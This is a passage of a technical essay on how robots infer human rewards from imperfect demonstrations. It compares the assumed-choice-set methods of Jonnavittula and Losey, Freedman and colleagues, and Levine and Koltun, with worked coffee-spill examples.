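Jonnavittula and Losey's robot generates alternatives by altering the demonstrations it already has, because it can't wait for its user to show everything they can do. Someone who produced a certain trajectory with a joystick could probably also have produced a slightly different one, or one that took less effort. The robot adds only such trajectories to its assumed choice set, so it treats the demonstrations as the limit of what the user can do.

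### Three ways to alter a demonstration

To imitate slips of the thumb on the joystick, the robot draws a random vector $\sigma$ and uses it to bend the demonstrated trajectory $\xi$ into an alternative $\xi'$:

$$\xi' = \xi + A\sigma$$

The matrix $A$ sets the shape of the bend. Each new draw of $\sigma$ gives another alternative, which Jonnavittula and Losey call a noisy deformation.

Their other two kinds of alternative come from making the user's job easier. Carrying a cup across a kitchen takes a long series of joystick commands, each of which costs effort and attention, and a less attentive user would have left some of them out. Write $U = [u^1, u^2, \ldots]$ for the series of commands and $g(U)$ for the trajectory that the arm follows when it carries them out. The robot looks for commands that nearly reproduce the demonstration with less input:

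$$\xi' = g(U^*), \qquad U^* = \arg\min_U \; \|\xi - g(U)\|^2 + \lambda \|U\|_1^2$$

The first term penalises any departure from the demonstration. The second penalises the total size of the commands, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between staying close to the demonstration and saving effort.

A small example of our own shows what this does. Suppose that the user gave one command of size 10 to move the arm and one of size 2 to straighten the cup, and that each command has an effect equal to its size. The best solution shrinks both commands by the same amount and stops at zero:

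| $\lambda$ | Command to move the arm | Command to straighten the cup |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the demonstration) | 10 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 |

At 0.25, the imagined user no longer straightens the cup, which is the kind of alternative the robot needs. At 1, the arm also stops halfway across the table.

Precise control also requires constant changes of command. The user adjusts the cup's position, rotates it upright and then fixes the position again, when holding the joystick still would be easier. To generate alternatives with more consistent inputs, the robot penalises the changes instead of the commands:

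$$U^* = \arg\min_U \; \|\xi - g(U)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_t \|u^t - u^{t-1}\|^2$$

Under the same simplification as before, two successive commands of 9 and 3 become 7 and 5 when $\lambda$ is 1, and both approach 6 as $\lambda$ grows. The total push stays at 12, while the adjustment from one command to the next shrinks toward zero.

Sparse and consistent alternatives both pass through $g$, so the joystick can always produce them. The noise formula bends the trajectory directly, so the joystick may be unable to produce the result. For example, if the joystick cannot keep a cup upright, a random bend may still bring the cup closer to upright than any joystick command could. A noisy deformation can therefore add an option that the user would have preferred but never had, which is the error the approach is meant to avoid.

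### From a list of trajectories to a belief about the reward

Algorithm 1 in Jonnavittula and Losey's paper uses these alternatives to infer the reward. The robot starts its assumed choice set $\hat{C}$ with the demonstrations, then generates alternatives from each one and adds them to the set. It then calculates the posterior probability of each candidate reward with the usual Boltzmann formula, except that the denominator now sums over the trajectories in $\hat{C}$. Because $\hat{C}$ is small, the robot can compute this sum directly.

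Going through the candidates one by one works only if there are finitely many. In their user study, the weights could take any value, so Jonnavittula and Losey used Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a standard way to explore a continuous distribution. The sampler starts from some set of weights $\theta$ and proposes a small random change to $\theta'$. If the new weights are more probable given the demonstrations, it moves there. If they are less probable, it still moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the two posteriors:

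$$P(\text{move to } \theta') = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{P(\theta' \mid \mathcal{D}, \hat{C})}{P(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}, \hat{C})}\right\}$$

That rule assumes the sampler is as likely to propose the change from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ as the reverse. The rule uses only a ratio, so the robot never has to add up the probabilities of all possible weights.

The coffee user can spill only 75% or 100% and has shown 75% three times. Suppose beta is absorbed into the weight, and weights of 0 and −5 have equal prior probability. A sampler at 0 always accepts a proposed move to −5, which represents a clear dislike of spilling, but at −5 it accepts a move back to 0 only 27% of the time. After many steps, it has visited each region of weights roughly in proportion to the region's posterior probability, and the robot uses the average of the visited weights as its estimate. Because no finite weight fits this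 user best, the sampler also needs a prior that keeps the weights within bounds.

### Why random changes alone are not enough

The coffee example shows why noisy deformations can fail, even though they supply as many similar alternatives as anyone could want. The calculations from here to the end of the discussion of effort are our own.

Suppose the user shows a 75% spill and the robot's random changes produce one trajectory that spills 70% and one that spills 80%. A user who wants to avoid spilling would rank them 70, 75, 80, and a user who wants to spill would rank them in reverse. The demonstration is in the middle either way, so with beta at 5 it has a probability of 32.6% under both rewards. The robot therefore still gives each reward a 50% probability, however many demonstrations of this kind it sees.

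If the weight on spilled coffee can take any value, the robot does draw a conclusion, but a wrong one. The likelihood is then

$$P(75\% \mid \theta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.05\,\theta} + e^{-0.05\,\theta}}$$

which peaks at $\theta = 0$, the reward of someone who doesn't care about the coffee at all. The peak is shallow. The likelihood is 33.3% at 0, 32.6% at −5 and 24.5% at −20, so a few demonstrations barely move the robot from its prior. But after a hundred 75% spills, a weight of −5 would be only about an eighth as probable as indifference if the two started out equal.

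With a single feature, a standard learner infers that the person dislikes the feature if the demonstration has less of it than the average assumed option. Random changes scattered evenly around the demonstration average out to the demonstration itself, so they cannot show whether the person wants more or less of the feature. They provide the clearest evidence when the person was already doing well. For example, they would work if the user had carried the cup perfectly upright, because any tilt from there spills more.

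Alternatives that take less effort change the average result. People usually spend effort on what they care about, so reducing that effort tends to make the result worse in that respect. If the user keeps pushing the joystick to straighten the cup, a version of the trip with fewer corrections might spill 90%. Comparing 75% with 90% raises the probability of "avoid spilling" to 68% after one demonstration and 90% after three. The same comparison works for someone who deliberately tips the cup. Tipping it also takes effort, so the lower-effort version of their trip spills less, and the robot correctly infers that they wanted to spill.

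Algorithm 1 does not fix how many alternatives of each kind to generate, and the number matters because every trajectory adds a term to the denominator:

| Alternatives to the 75% spill | "Avoid spilling" after one demonstration |
|---|---|
| 70 and 80% (noise) | 50% |
| 90% (less effort) | 68% |
| 70, 80 and 90% | 59% |
| Ten trajectories at 70%, ten at 80% and one at 90% | 52% |

A designer who adds plenty of noisy deformations to be thorough will drown out the one informative comparison.

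With a lazier trajectory as the only alternative, the learner can't tell how much the user dislikes spilling. Random changes to the demonstration help by adding alternatives at 70% and 80%, which give a best-fitting weight of −8.3. However, this weight depends on how large the designer makes the changes. If they are twice as large, the alternatives are at 65% and 85% and the best-fitting weight is −4.0, although the user and the demonstration are the same.

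### When less effort gives a better result

The assumption that effort improves the result can also be false, including for the people whom assistive robots are supposed to serve. When a user with a tremor tries to carry coffee, the tremor shows up as rapid changes in the joystick commands, and the rule for consistent inputs smooths these out. The result is a steadier trip that spills, say, 60%, which the user would have been delighted with but couldn't have produced. A robot that compares the user's 75% spill with this alternative gives "avoid spilling" a probability of 32% after one demonstration and about 10% after three. The robot again makes the original mistake and is falsely certain of it, because the supposedly simpler trajectory is outside the user's choice set. The same happens with a beginner who overcorrects, though the beginner may improve.

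Effort is also misleading when people can best get what they want by doing little. If a person wants the arm to stay away from them, and it would have stayed away without any commands, they would have liked the alternative with the least effort best. Their joystick input then counts as evidence against their actual preference.

Even when simplifying the commands makes the right feature worse, it can also change other features. Suppose the demonstration spilled 75% of the coffee and took ten seconds, while the lazier version would have spilled 90% and taken eight. The user may have accepted two extra seconds to save some coffee, or may have liked the longer trip. The comparison supports both explanations, so the robot will think it somewhat more likely that the user enjoys slow trips. It needs other alternatives, in which time and spilling vary separately, to tell the explanations apart.

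### Four simulated worlds

Jonnavittula and Losey first tested the method on simulated people with different levels of rationality, in four environments that each imposed a different handicap:

| Environment | What the simulated person was trying to do | Handicap |
|---|---|---|
| Lavaworld | Steer a point to a goal while avoiding lava | Could see only a limited distance around the point |
| Cartpole | Keep an upside-down pendulum upright | Could change the command only every so often |
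| Lander | Land a craft on the moon | Could change the command only every so often |
| Swarm | Take three race cars through an obstacle course | Could steer only one car at a time while all three moved |

The restriction in Cartpole and Lander imitates human reaction time. Lavaworld instead restricts how far a person can see, so they may miss a better route that they were physically able to take. In the terms used earlier, this is closer to an oversight than a limitation.

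Four learners received the demonstrations. The first, called Ideal, used the simulated person's true choice set. The second, a conventional Bayesian learner, assumed that the person could have produced any trajectory. The third compared each demonstration only with noisy deformations, making it a version of the earlier method D-REX without its ranking step. The fourth used Algorithm 1.

Algorithm 1 used simulated people's flawed demonstrations to infer what they wanted. The conventional learner ended with less entropy than Ideal, so it was overconfident, while the noise learner and Algorithm 1 both ended with more. Jonnavittula and Losey take this as support for their claim that underestimating a person's options is risk-averse. But because the noise learner and Algorithm 1 both had more entropy than Ideal, entropy can't explain why one is more useful than the other. That requires comparing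 the probability each gives to the true reward, since a learner that stays at its prior is risk-averse too.

The simulations made the task easier in two ways. The researchers wrote a short list of possible rewards for each environment by hand, so a learner only had to pick from that list. The simulated people also chose their demonstrations as the learners assumed, with random errors governed by beta, while real people might not follow that formula.

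### Ten students and a robot arm

For the user study, Jonnavittula and Losey recruited ten Virginia Tech students with an average age of 22. The students used a two-axis joystick to steer a seven-joint Franka Emika robot arm, and demonstrated each of three tasks three to five times. The researchers made sure that nobody could demonstrate any of the tasks properly.

In the first task, the arm had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle. It had to rotate to get past the obstacle, but the joystick controlled only the position of its hand. In the second, the students had to stack a marker carefully while the researchers injected noise into the arm's motion. The noise caused errors that varied from one attempt to the next, so they resembled slips more than a limitation, although they came from the machine and not the student. In the third, the coffee task, the researchers linked the arm's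 movement to its rotation, so that moving the cup across the table also tilted it.

Each set of demonstrations went to three learners: the conventional Bayesian learner, the noise learner and Algorithm 1. Every student saw the results of all three, in an order the researchers varied to cancel out order effects. There was no Ideal learner this time, because nobody can list everything a student could have done with a joystick.

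Jonnavittula and Losey measured the results in two ways. Error is the distance between the true weights and the average of the weights that the robot considered probable. Regret is the true reward of the best possible trajectory minus the true reward of the trajectory that the robot chose:

$$\text{Regret} = r_\theta(\xi^*) - r_\theta(\xi_{\text{robot}})$$

The reference point $\xi^*$ is the best the robot could do, not the student's best attempt, so a robot that copied the student perfectly would still have regret. This is roughly what happened to the conventional learner, which reproduced the students' flawed behaviour. The noise learner also failed to infer what the students intended. Algorithm 1 had lower error and regret than both, and its trajectories were close to the best possible.

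The students also watched what each robot had learned and rated, on seven-point scales, whether it had learned their objective, behaved intuitively and gone beyond their demonstrations, and whether they would trust it and use it again. Algorithm 1 scored higher than both of the others, and one student called it "by far the best and the only one I would trust". The differences in ratings were significant at the 1% level.

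The results show that a robot can do better than its teachers using only their flawed demonstrations. They also agree with the coffee arithmetic, in which the robot learns little from noisy alternatives and more from easier ones. But the experiment didn't test a learner that used only sparse inputs or only consistent ones, so it can't show which of the two rules led to the improvement, or whether the robot needs both.

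The study had only ten participants, though each of them tried every learner on every task, which removes much of the variation between people. A more serious limit is that the participants were young students, while the method is meant for elderly, disabled and inexperienced users. The researchers gave the students a handicap by altering the controls. If the robot knows how its own controls work, $g$ can include that handicap, and every simplified trip with the coffee then tilts the cup in the same way as the student's. But $g$ does not describe a tremor or a slow reaction, which comes from the person. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the method would work for someone with such a handicap, and the tremor example gives a reason to doubt it.

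The researchers also set the tasks and chose the features, and they could measure error because they knew the true weights on those features. A person at home would have their own preferences, which might depend on something that no feature measures. The study also didn't test whether the inference was risk-averse with real people, since that would have required an Ideal learner for comparison. Low error and regret are arguably more important than extra entropy, but they don't show that the inference was risk-averse.

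Jonnavittula and Losey concede that their rules for generating alternatives need tuning and that the right settings may depend on the environment. In the small example with two commands, raising $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 1 turned a user who neglects the cup into one who doesn't finish the trip. A designer who knows the true reward in a laboratory can check which setting leads the robot to it, but this check isn't possible with a new user, whose true reward is unknown.

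No independent team appears to have published a replication of these experiments. Jonnavittula included the approach in a 2024 doctoral dissertation, *Teaching Robots using Interactive Imitation Learning*, and recommended it for homes where people may lack the expertise or patience to demonstrate a task perfectly. The dissertation uses it only when the robot gets no corrections, and uses a different algorithm when corrections are plentiful. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) also has a robot reason about actions that the person did not show, but it uses a different method and does not repeat the 2020 study.

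### Adding corrections and preferences

The closest published work, from the same university, is Mehta and Losey's *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022). It also used comparison with nearby alternatives, but only noisy ones. People could teach the robot by guiding its arm by hand through a whole task, pushing it to correct part of a movement, or ranking trajectories it had performed.

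Their learner creates alternatives with the formula for noisy deformations, using a matrix that turns random numbers into smooth bends in the path. It then considers one pair at a time and assumes that the person preferred what they did, $\xi$, to the bent version, $\xi'$, with probability

$$P(\xi \succ \xi') = \frac{\exp R(\xi)}{\exp R(\xi) + \exp R(\xi')}$$

where $R$ is the total reward along the trajectory. This is the Boltzmann formula with a choice set of two. For a correction, the learner compares the new segment both with bent versions of itself and with the robot's original movement. For a ranking, it uses only the trajectories that the person ranked. Training adjusts the reward until the preferred member of each pair scores higher.

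Mehta and Losey represent the reward with neural networks instead of a weighted sum of given features, so the designer doesn't have to foresee what the person will care about. With a weighted sum, noisy alternatives on both sides of a 75% spill push the learner towards indifference. A network can instead satisfy every comparison with a reward that is highest at 75% and lower on either side. If all the alternatives are noisy ones, the learner goes back to copying the demonstration, as if the person wanted exactly what they did.

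Their first simulation is consistent with this. Fifteen simulated people taught a robot arm to carry coffee either close to a table or around a laptop, in six interactions. When the new method received only demonstrations, it had higher regret than behaviour cloning, which trains a robot to copy the person's actions. With two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings, it had lower regret than behaviour cloning and two other methods that learn without being given features. It also performed about as well as a Bayesian learner, based on the work of Jeon and colleagues, that was given the right features from the start. The additional feedback seems to have helped more than the comparison with nearby alternatives.

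Mehta and Losey then recruited 15 people, who each taught one of three tasks to all four learners that work without given features. In the task of keeping away from the user, the new method had significantly less regret than every competitor. In the other two, carrying a cup close to the table and scooping and pouring, it beat two competitors, but its advantage over behaviour cloning was not significant. The participants thought it had learned better than all three competitors, though they did not significantly prefer using it to behaviour cloning.

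Only five people taught each task, and the learners received different kinds of feedback. Behaviour cloning received six demonstrations, while the new method received a mixture of three kinds of feedback, so the comparison shows the value of the whole system but can't isolate the role of the alternatives. Mehta and Losey point out that speed may also have influenced the ratings, because the two less popular methods took more than 15 minutes on average and the others took about ten.

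Further simulations tested what happens when the designer knows the relevant features. In one, ten simulated people gave 20 demonstrations and corrections to the new method and to two methods built around features. With all the features available, the new method matched both of them on one task, did worse than one of them on another, and did worse than both on the third, carrying a cup upright. With no features available, it did better on all three tasks.

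In another simulation, 500 people each gave one demonstration and then ranked ten pairs of trajectories. A Bayesian learner with all three relevant features outperformed the new method. When one feature was missing, the learner got worse as it received more rankings, because it treated each one as evidence about the two features it included. The coffee robot's growing certainty followed the same pattern, but its error was in the choice set rather than the features.

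Mehta and Losey say their method assumes that people's input is right on average. They give the example of a teacher who can't reach the far side of a table, so every demonstration stops partway to the goal. Random changes to these demonstrations can't correct for the teacher's limited reach. Mehta and Losey suggest that the robot could rely on rankings instead, since the teacher can still recognise a movement that reaches the far side. Their experiments did not include such a teacher, and a robot would first have to find out which kind of feedback the limitation had affected.

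## Is it safer to assume too few options or too many?

Jonnavittula and Losey recommend that robots assume too few options rather than too many, while Freedman and colleagues recommended the opposite in the same year. Jonnavittula and Losey cite Freedman and colleagues' paper as among the most relevant to their own, but they don't discuss the disagreement.

### Five kinds of wrong choice set

Freedman and colleagues start from the shopper who buys the expensive peanuts without noticing the cheap ones. The shopper's choice set contains one packet, and the robot's assumed choice set contains two. To classify such errors, they look at how the assumed set overlaps with the true one, and at whether the person could have chosen the best option found in either set, judged by the person's true reward. The letter A means that the person could have chosen it, and B means that they couldn't. The coffee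 examples in this table are our own, for a user who wants to avoid spilling:

| Class | The assumed set is | Could the person choose the best option? | True choice set | Assumed choice set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too small | Yes | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100% | 0, 25% |
| A2 | Too large | Yes | 0, 25% | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100% |
| A3 | Partly wrong | Yes | 0, 25, 75% | 0, 50, 100% |
| B2 | Too large | No | 75, 100% | 0, 25, 50, 75, 100% |
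| B3 | Partly wrong | No | 75, 100% | 0, 25, 50, 75% |

"Partly wrong" means that the assumed set includes some options the person lacked and omits some they had. There is no B1, because a set of only options the person had can't contain a better one they lacked. The original coffee example and the peanut example both belong to B2.

The classification leaves out people who choose something outside the assumed set. If a robot observes such a choice, its set must be wrong, and Freedman and colleagues recommend that it fall back on some safe behaviour. Jonnavittula and Losey's robot never observes one, because it adds every demonstration to its assumed set before it starts learning.

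### The simulations

Freedman and colleagues tested the five classes in four simulated worlds, each a 20-by-20 grid with lava on some squares. A robot starts in the top left corner and can move one square at a time, including diagonally, until it reaches the goal in the bottom right corner or has taken 35 steps. Its reward is a weighted sum of the lava it touches, whether it reaches the goal, and the number of steps it takes. The learner was given the weight on the goal and had to infer the other two, starting from a uniform prior that included the true values.

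For each grid, the researchers listed every route that would be best under at least one candidate reward. They then drew random pairs of true and assumed choice sets from this list, six pairs per class in each grid, which makes 24 cases per class. The simulated person always showed the best route in the true set. Two learners applied the Boltzmann formula to that route, one with the true set and one with the assumed set, and each then planned the best route for its average inferred weights. Regret is the difference between the two planned routes under the true reward:

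$$\text{Regret} = r_{\theta^*}(\xi_{\text{true set}}) - r_{\theta^*}(\xi_{\text{assumed set}})$$

Regret here is measured against a learner that knows the person's choice set but may still plan a poor route, so it is negative when the wrong set leads to better behaviour than the right one. In Jonnavittula and Losey's user study, regret was measured against the best possible trajectory and so could never be negative.

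| Class | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A1 (too small, best option available) | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 (too large, best option available) | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 (partly wrong, best option available) | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 (too large, best option unavailable) | 0.228 | 0.64 |
| B3 (partly wrong, best option unavailable) | 2.059 | 6.38 |

The median regret was zero in every class, so the wrong set often changed the learner's beliefs too little to affect the robot's performance. A few bad cases account for the high mean in B3. The worst had a regret of 24.7, about half the total for all 24 cases, and without it the mean would be about 1.1. The highest regret was 1.64 in B2 and 1.17 in A3.

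These averages are imprecise. Dividing each standard deviation by the square root of 24 gives a standard error of about 0.10 for A1, 0.13 for B2 and 1.3 for B3, and all five means are less than two standard errors from zero. The simulations show convincingly that B3 can be disastrous, but they are much weaker evidence about how the other classes rank. The A1 and A2 results also mirror each other to the last digit, which would be very unlikely with two independent sets of random draws. The A2 cases are probably the A1 cases with the two sets swapped, in which case they add no separate evidence.

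### Why the gains and losses cancel

Freedman and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, assuming the wrong choice set does no harm on average. Take the earlier user who shows a 0% spill, as they would from either a small set of 0 and 25% or the large set of all five outcomes. A robot that assumes the small set assigns "avoid spilling" a probability of 78%, and one that assumes the large set assigns it 99%. Wrongly assuming the large set therefore raises that probability by 21 percentage points, and wrongly assuming the small set lowers it by the same amount.

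The general proof has the same structure. Let $R(C, c)$ be the true reward that a robot earns after it has inferred a reward from the choice $c$ using the set $C$. When $X$ is the true set and $Y$ the assumed one, regret is

$$R(X, c) - R(Y, c)$$

Swapping the sets reverses the sign of the regret, so if each pair is equally likely in either order, the expected regret is zero.

This result gives a robot's designer little reassurance. The zero is an average of gains and losses, and individual cases in A1 and A2 varied far more than their means. The proof also requires the designer to be as likely to underestimate a person's options as to overestimate them, but a robot that always assumes every possible trajectory can only overestimate them. Finally, the person has to make the same choice from both sets. The coffee user who spills 75% would have spilled nothing if they could have chosen from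 all five outcomes, and the shopper would have bought the cheaper peanuts if they had noticed them. The theorem therefore doesn't cover B2 and B3, where people fail to do what they want.

It seems to cover A3 too, although Freedman and colleagues apply it only to A1 and A2. Swapping the sets in an A3 pair gives another A3 pair, and the person still chooses the same best option. The mean regret of −0.001 is consistent with this.

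### How the learner infers the opposite of the truth

An example from Freedman and colleagues shows why B3 is so much worse than B2. The simulated person dislikes both lava and long routes but has only two routes to choose from, both poor. They pick the one with slightly less lava.

In the B2 version, the robot assumes that the person could also have taken some shorter routes with just as much lava. It correctly infers that they dislike lava, because they avoided the route with more of it. It also infers that they like long routes, because they passed up the shorter ones. In the B3 version, the assumed set leaves out the person's other route, and every remaining alternative is shorter and has less lava than the chosen one. The robot therefore infers that the person likes both lava and long routes, and acting on this belief leads to high regret.

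The coffee examples in the first table follow the same pattern. When the user shows a 75% spill, the B2 robot gives "avoid spilling" a probability of 8%, while the B3 robot, whose set lacks the 100% spill, gives it 2%. Including that one worse option raises the probability slightly, but not enough to offset the three better options in the B2 set.

If a B2 set contains all the person's options, and they had more than one, it must include something worse than their choice. But the peanut shopper had only one option, and the packet they bought was the worst in the robot's assumed set. The robot therefore infers the reverse of the shopper's preferences, even though its only error was to assume too many options.

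Freedman and colleagues also built a fifth grid to test a more realistic bias. People tend to think that a task ends at its goal, so the simulated person considered only routes that finished there. The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and also considered a route that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. The person never considered that route and demonstrated a long one through lava. The robot inferred that the person had rejected the lava-free route and formed a badly wrong belief, with a regret of 0.666. This is nearly three times the B2 average, though it comes from a single case that the researchers designed.

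In that experiment the robot failed because the set of routes it assumed was too large. Limiting the set to routes that end at the goal would have avoided the error.

### Comparing the two recommendations

Freedman and colleagues nevertheless suggest "erring on the side of specifying a large" assumed set. They reason that a larger set makes A2, where regret tended to be negative, more likely and B3, where regret was sometimes enormous, less likely. They present this as a possible strategy for future work to test.

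Their reasoning overlooks that any option added to the set might be better than anything the person could do, and a single such option moves the case from A to B. A designer who assumes a large set will get A2 with some people and B2 with others. If the person does their best, any assumed set that contains their demonstration and lies within their true choice set belongs to A1, so Jonnavittula and Losey's advice amounts to aiming for A1.

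The published averages give a rough idea of when each strategy is better. Let $p$ be the proportion of people for whom the large set includes something better than they could do. The large set has a lower expected regret than the small one if

$$-0.04\,(1-p) + 0.228\,p < 0.04$$

which is true when $p$ is below about 30%. The averages are too imprecise for anyone to rely on that figure, but the calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. In three of Freedman and colleagues' five classes, the person can show the best option in either set. In Jonnavittula and Losey's user study, nobody could perform any of the tasks properly, so $p$ was close to 100%. A small set is the better choice for a beginner with a joystick, and a large one may be better for an expert.

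The two papers also use different criteria, since Jonnavittula and Losey's propositions compare worst cases and Freedman and colleagues compare averages over random cases. A designer who cares mainly about avoiding disasters could accept both papers' results and still prefer the small set of options, because at worst the robot learns nothing from it.

But the small set is safe only if it lies within the person's choice set, and Jonnavittula and Losey's generated alternatives may not. When their rule for consistent inputs smooths out a user's tremor, it adds a steadier trip that the user couldn't have made and leaves out most of the clumsier trips that they could have. This produces a B3 set with few options. Their propositions about overestimating and underestimating don't cover this case, because they assume that one set contains the other. Freedman and colleagues most want to avoid this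 case, and a sufficiently large set would avoid it by including the clumsier trips.

Neither paper tests the other's proposal. Freedman and colleagues drew their options from routes that are each ideal for some reward, and they acknowledge that random subsets of such routes are not a realistic model of people. Their options would not include a lazier version of someone's coffee trip that spills more coffee and gains nothing.

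### The unexplained sign of the entropy results

The papers' results on confidence also differ. Smaller assumed sets made learners less confident in Jonnavittula and Losey's simulations but tended to make them overconfident in the grid experiments. Freedman and colleagues measure overconfidence as the entropy of the learner with the true set minus that of the learner with the assumed set. The average was +0.256 for sets that were too small (A1) and −0.256 for sets that were too large (A2).

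The preprint, the workshop version by Freedman and colleagues, and the copy on Freedman's website all have the same definition, signs and numbers, so the error isn't a misprint in one edition. None of the three includes a correction.

This result is compatible with Jonnavittula and Losey's proof because the learner used a finite beta. We still need to explain why a smaller set would raise confidence on average.

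This doesn't happen on average in a small test of our own. We used the five coffee outcomes and a user who shows 0%, which is the best option in every set that contains it. There are 50 ways to pick a true set and a smaller assumed set inside it, if both contain 0% and the assumed set has at least two options. With beta at 5, the smaller set makes the learner less confident in 34 of these pairs, equally confident in 7 and more confident in 9. The average entropy change is −0.16 bits, the opposite sign to the published result for A1. The counts are the same with beta at 1.

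Other sets of options can reverse the average result, but the reversal was tiny in the case we tried. In that case, three alternatives were almost as good as the demonstration and a fourth spilled the whole cup. With beta at 1, a learner that compared the demonstration with one of these alternatives, chosen at random, ended with an average entropy of 0.960 bits, and one that compared it with all four ended with 0.967. The grid experiments had many more candidate rewards and an unreported beta, so a larger reversal is possible there.

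A subtraction done the wrong way round would also explain the result. If the signs were flipped, the result in A1 would agree with Jonnavittula and Losey. A flip would also fit Freedman and colleagues' explanation for negative regret, that a wrong set can make the robot more confident in the true reward. Average regret was lowest in A2, but according to the published signs, A2 made the robot less confident.

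Their regret table contains an error, because it gives A1 a lower quartile (0.1664) that is above its upper quartile (0). Reversing the signs without re-sorting the numbers would produce this, but so would swapping two columns, and the entropy table has its quartiles in the right order. The negative median for B2 could be correct, since adding better options can cancel the evidence from worse ones. The discrepancy in A1 and A2 remains unexplained, and resolving it would probably require rerunning the simulations.

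### Which options matter more than how many

Comparing small sets with large ones may be the wrong way to frame the choice. In the coffee example, the number of options can change a great deal without affecting the conclusion. Here the user shows a 75% spill, beta is 5 and the calculations are our own:

| Assumed options | Number | "Avoid spilling" |
|---|---|---|
| 75, 100% | 2 | 78% |
| 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100% | 6 | 78% |
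| 0, 75% | 2 | 2% |
| 0, 25, 50, 75% | 4 | 2% |

To see why, let $d$ be how much worse an assumed option is than the demonstration under the true reward, with a negative number for a better option. If the only other candidate is the opposite reward and both start out equally likely, the odds of the true one are

$$\frac{\sum e^{\beta d}}{\sum e^{-\beta d}}$$

where both sums run over the whole assumed set, including the demonstration itself at $d = 0$. Worse options mainly increase the top of the fraction, and better ones mainly increase the bottom. Because the terms are exponential, the options furthest from the demonstration count most. A robot can even include a few slightly better options that the person never had. If the user shows a 50% spill and the robot assumes 25, 40, 50 and 100%, it still gives "avoid spilling" a probability of 69%, because the full spill outweighs the two smaller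 ones.

Crawford and colleagues found something similar in their simulated shoppers. The error of 0.22 mentioned earlier arose when 10% of shoppers lacked a random product. When the same proportion lacked their favourite product instead, the estimated weight was too low by 0.35 if the favourite was slightly better than the runner-up, and by 0.74 if it was much better. The number of wrongly included products was the same throughout. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers widened the gap by spreading the products further apart.

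The same simulations suggest that leaving out options causes less error than adding unavailable ones. When half the shoppers lacked one random product, assuming the full range gave an average error of 36%, while smaller sets built from each shopper's own choices gave errors of 1% or less. When every shopper had the full range, the smaller sets gave errors of 0.6 to 1.2%, compared with 0.3% for the full set. However, these estimates used many choices from many shoppers, while a robot may see only three to five demonstrations from one person.

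Small sets can still mislead if they leave out the wrong options. In *Statistical properties of consideration sets*, Carson and Louviere (2014) criticise the common marketing practice of analysing only the products a shopper reports having considered. People tend to forget or omit products they were unlikely to buy, so the list contains mostly products they like.

Carson and Louviere show the effect with a simple model in which a product's value to the shopper is $U = wX + \varepsilon$. Here $X$ is a feature, $w$ is its weight and $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed noise. The product gets onto the list only if $U$ exceeds some cutoff $C$. Among listed products, a small increase in $X$ raises the average value by

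$$w\,(1 - \delta)$$

where $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how likely the product is to make the list. For a product with an even chance, their formula gives $\delta \approx 0.64$, so the feature appears to matter only about 36% as much as it really does. A product with an undesirable feature makes the list only if the shopper likes it for some other reason, which hides the effect of the feature.

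They add that an option left off the list is generally more informative than one on it. In the coffee example, the comparison with the mostly emptied cup reveals what the user wants, but a robot that considered only the user's better attempts would leave that cup out. Jonnavittula and Losey's rule for sparse inputs avoids this problem when it generates a clumsier trip, which may be why Algorithm 1 did better than the noise learner in their user study.

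The best assumed set would therefore contain options that are clearly worse than the demonstration and exclude better ones that the person couldn't have chosen. Nobody appears to have tested this by varying the number and quality of options separately. This rule is harder to apply when several features matter, because an option can be worse overall but better in one respect, like the lazier coffee trip that spilled more but took less time.

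A robot may be able to find out which options a person had, even though it can't reliably tell which options are better. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could look for implausible combinations of choice sets and behaviour, then check its assumed set with the person. For example, a coffee robot could ask whether its user can keep the cup level with the joystick, and use the answer to decide whether to count the upright trips as options the user turned down.

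## What if a demonstration is good only compared with small changes to it?

The robot misjudged what the peanut shopper wanted because it compared the packet they bought with a better one elsewhere in the shop. A learner can avoid that error, without knowing what the shopper noticed, by comparing each demonstration only with small changes to it. Eight years before Jonnavittula and Losey's paper, Levine and Koltun (2012) proposed such a method in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*. Their example is a skilled driver who takes every turn perfectly but chooses a poor route.

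That drive is locally optimal, which means that any small change to it, such as braking slightly harder, would lower the total reward. Taking another road would still have been much better. A conventional learner compares the drive with that alternative, so it may infer that the driver disliked the better road. Levine and Koltun's learner leaves the other road out of the calculation and learns from the driver's turns.

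They also wanted a faster calculation. The denominator of the Boltzmann formula covers every possible trajectory, and the work of computing it grows exponentially with the number of variables in the robot's state. Describing the region around one demonstration takes far less work.

### The shape of the hill around a demonstration

Write $u$ for the list of all the driver's actions, such as the positions of the wheel and pedals at each moment, and $r(u)$ for the total reward of the drive that results. Levine and Koltun assume that actions have predictable results, so $u$ determines the whole trajectory. Because actions vary continuously, the sum in the Boltzmann formula becomes an integral (beta is absorbed into the reward):

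$$P(u) = \frac{e^{r(u)}}{\int e^{r(\tilde u)}\, d\tilde u}$$

The integral covers all possible lists of actions $\tilde u$. To avoid computing it, Levine and Koltun replace the reward with its second-order expansion around the demonstration:

$$r(\tilde u) \approx r(u) + (\tilde u - u)^{\top} g + \tfrac{1}{2} (\tilde u - u)^{\top} H (\tilde u - u)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient, which measures how quickly the total reward changes as each action changes. $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the reward curves. At the top of a smooth hill, the gradient is zero and the reward curves downwards in every direction.

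With this expansion, the integrand is the exponential of a quadratic, which is a Gaussian bell curve. Completing the square gives its integral:

$$\int e^{r(\tilde u)}\, d\tilde u \approx e^{r(u)}\; e^{-\frac{1}{2} g^{\top} H^{-1} g}\; (2\pi)^{d/2}\; |{-H}|^{-1/2}$$

where $d$ is the number of action variables and the vertical bars denote a determinant. The factor $e^{r(u)}$ cancels against the numerator, and the logarithm of what remains is

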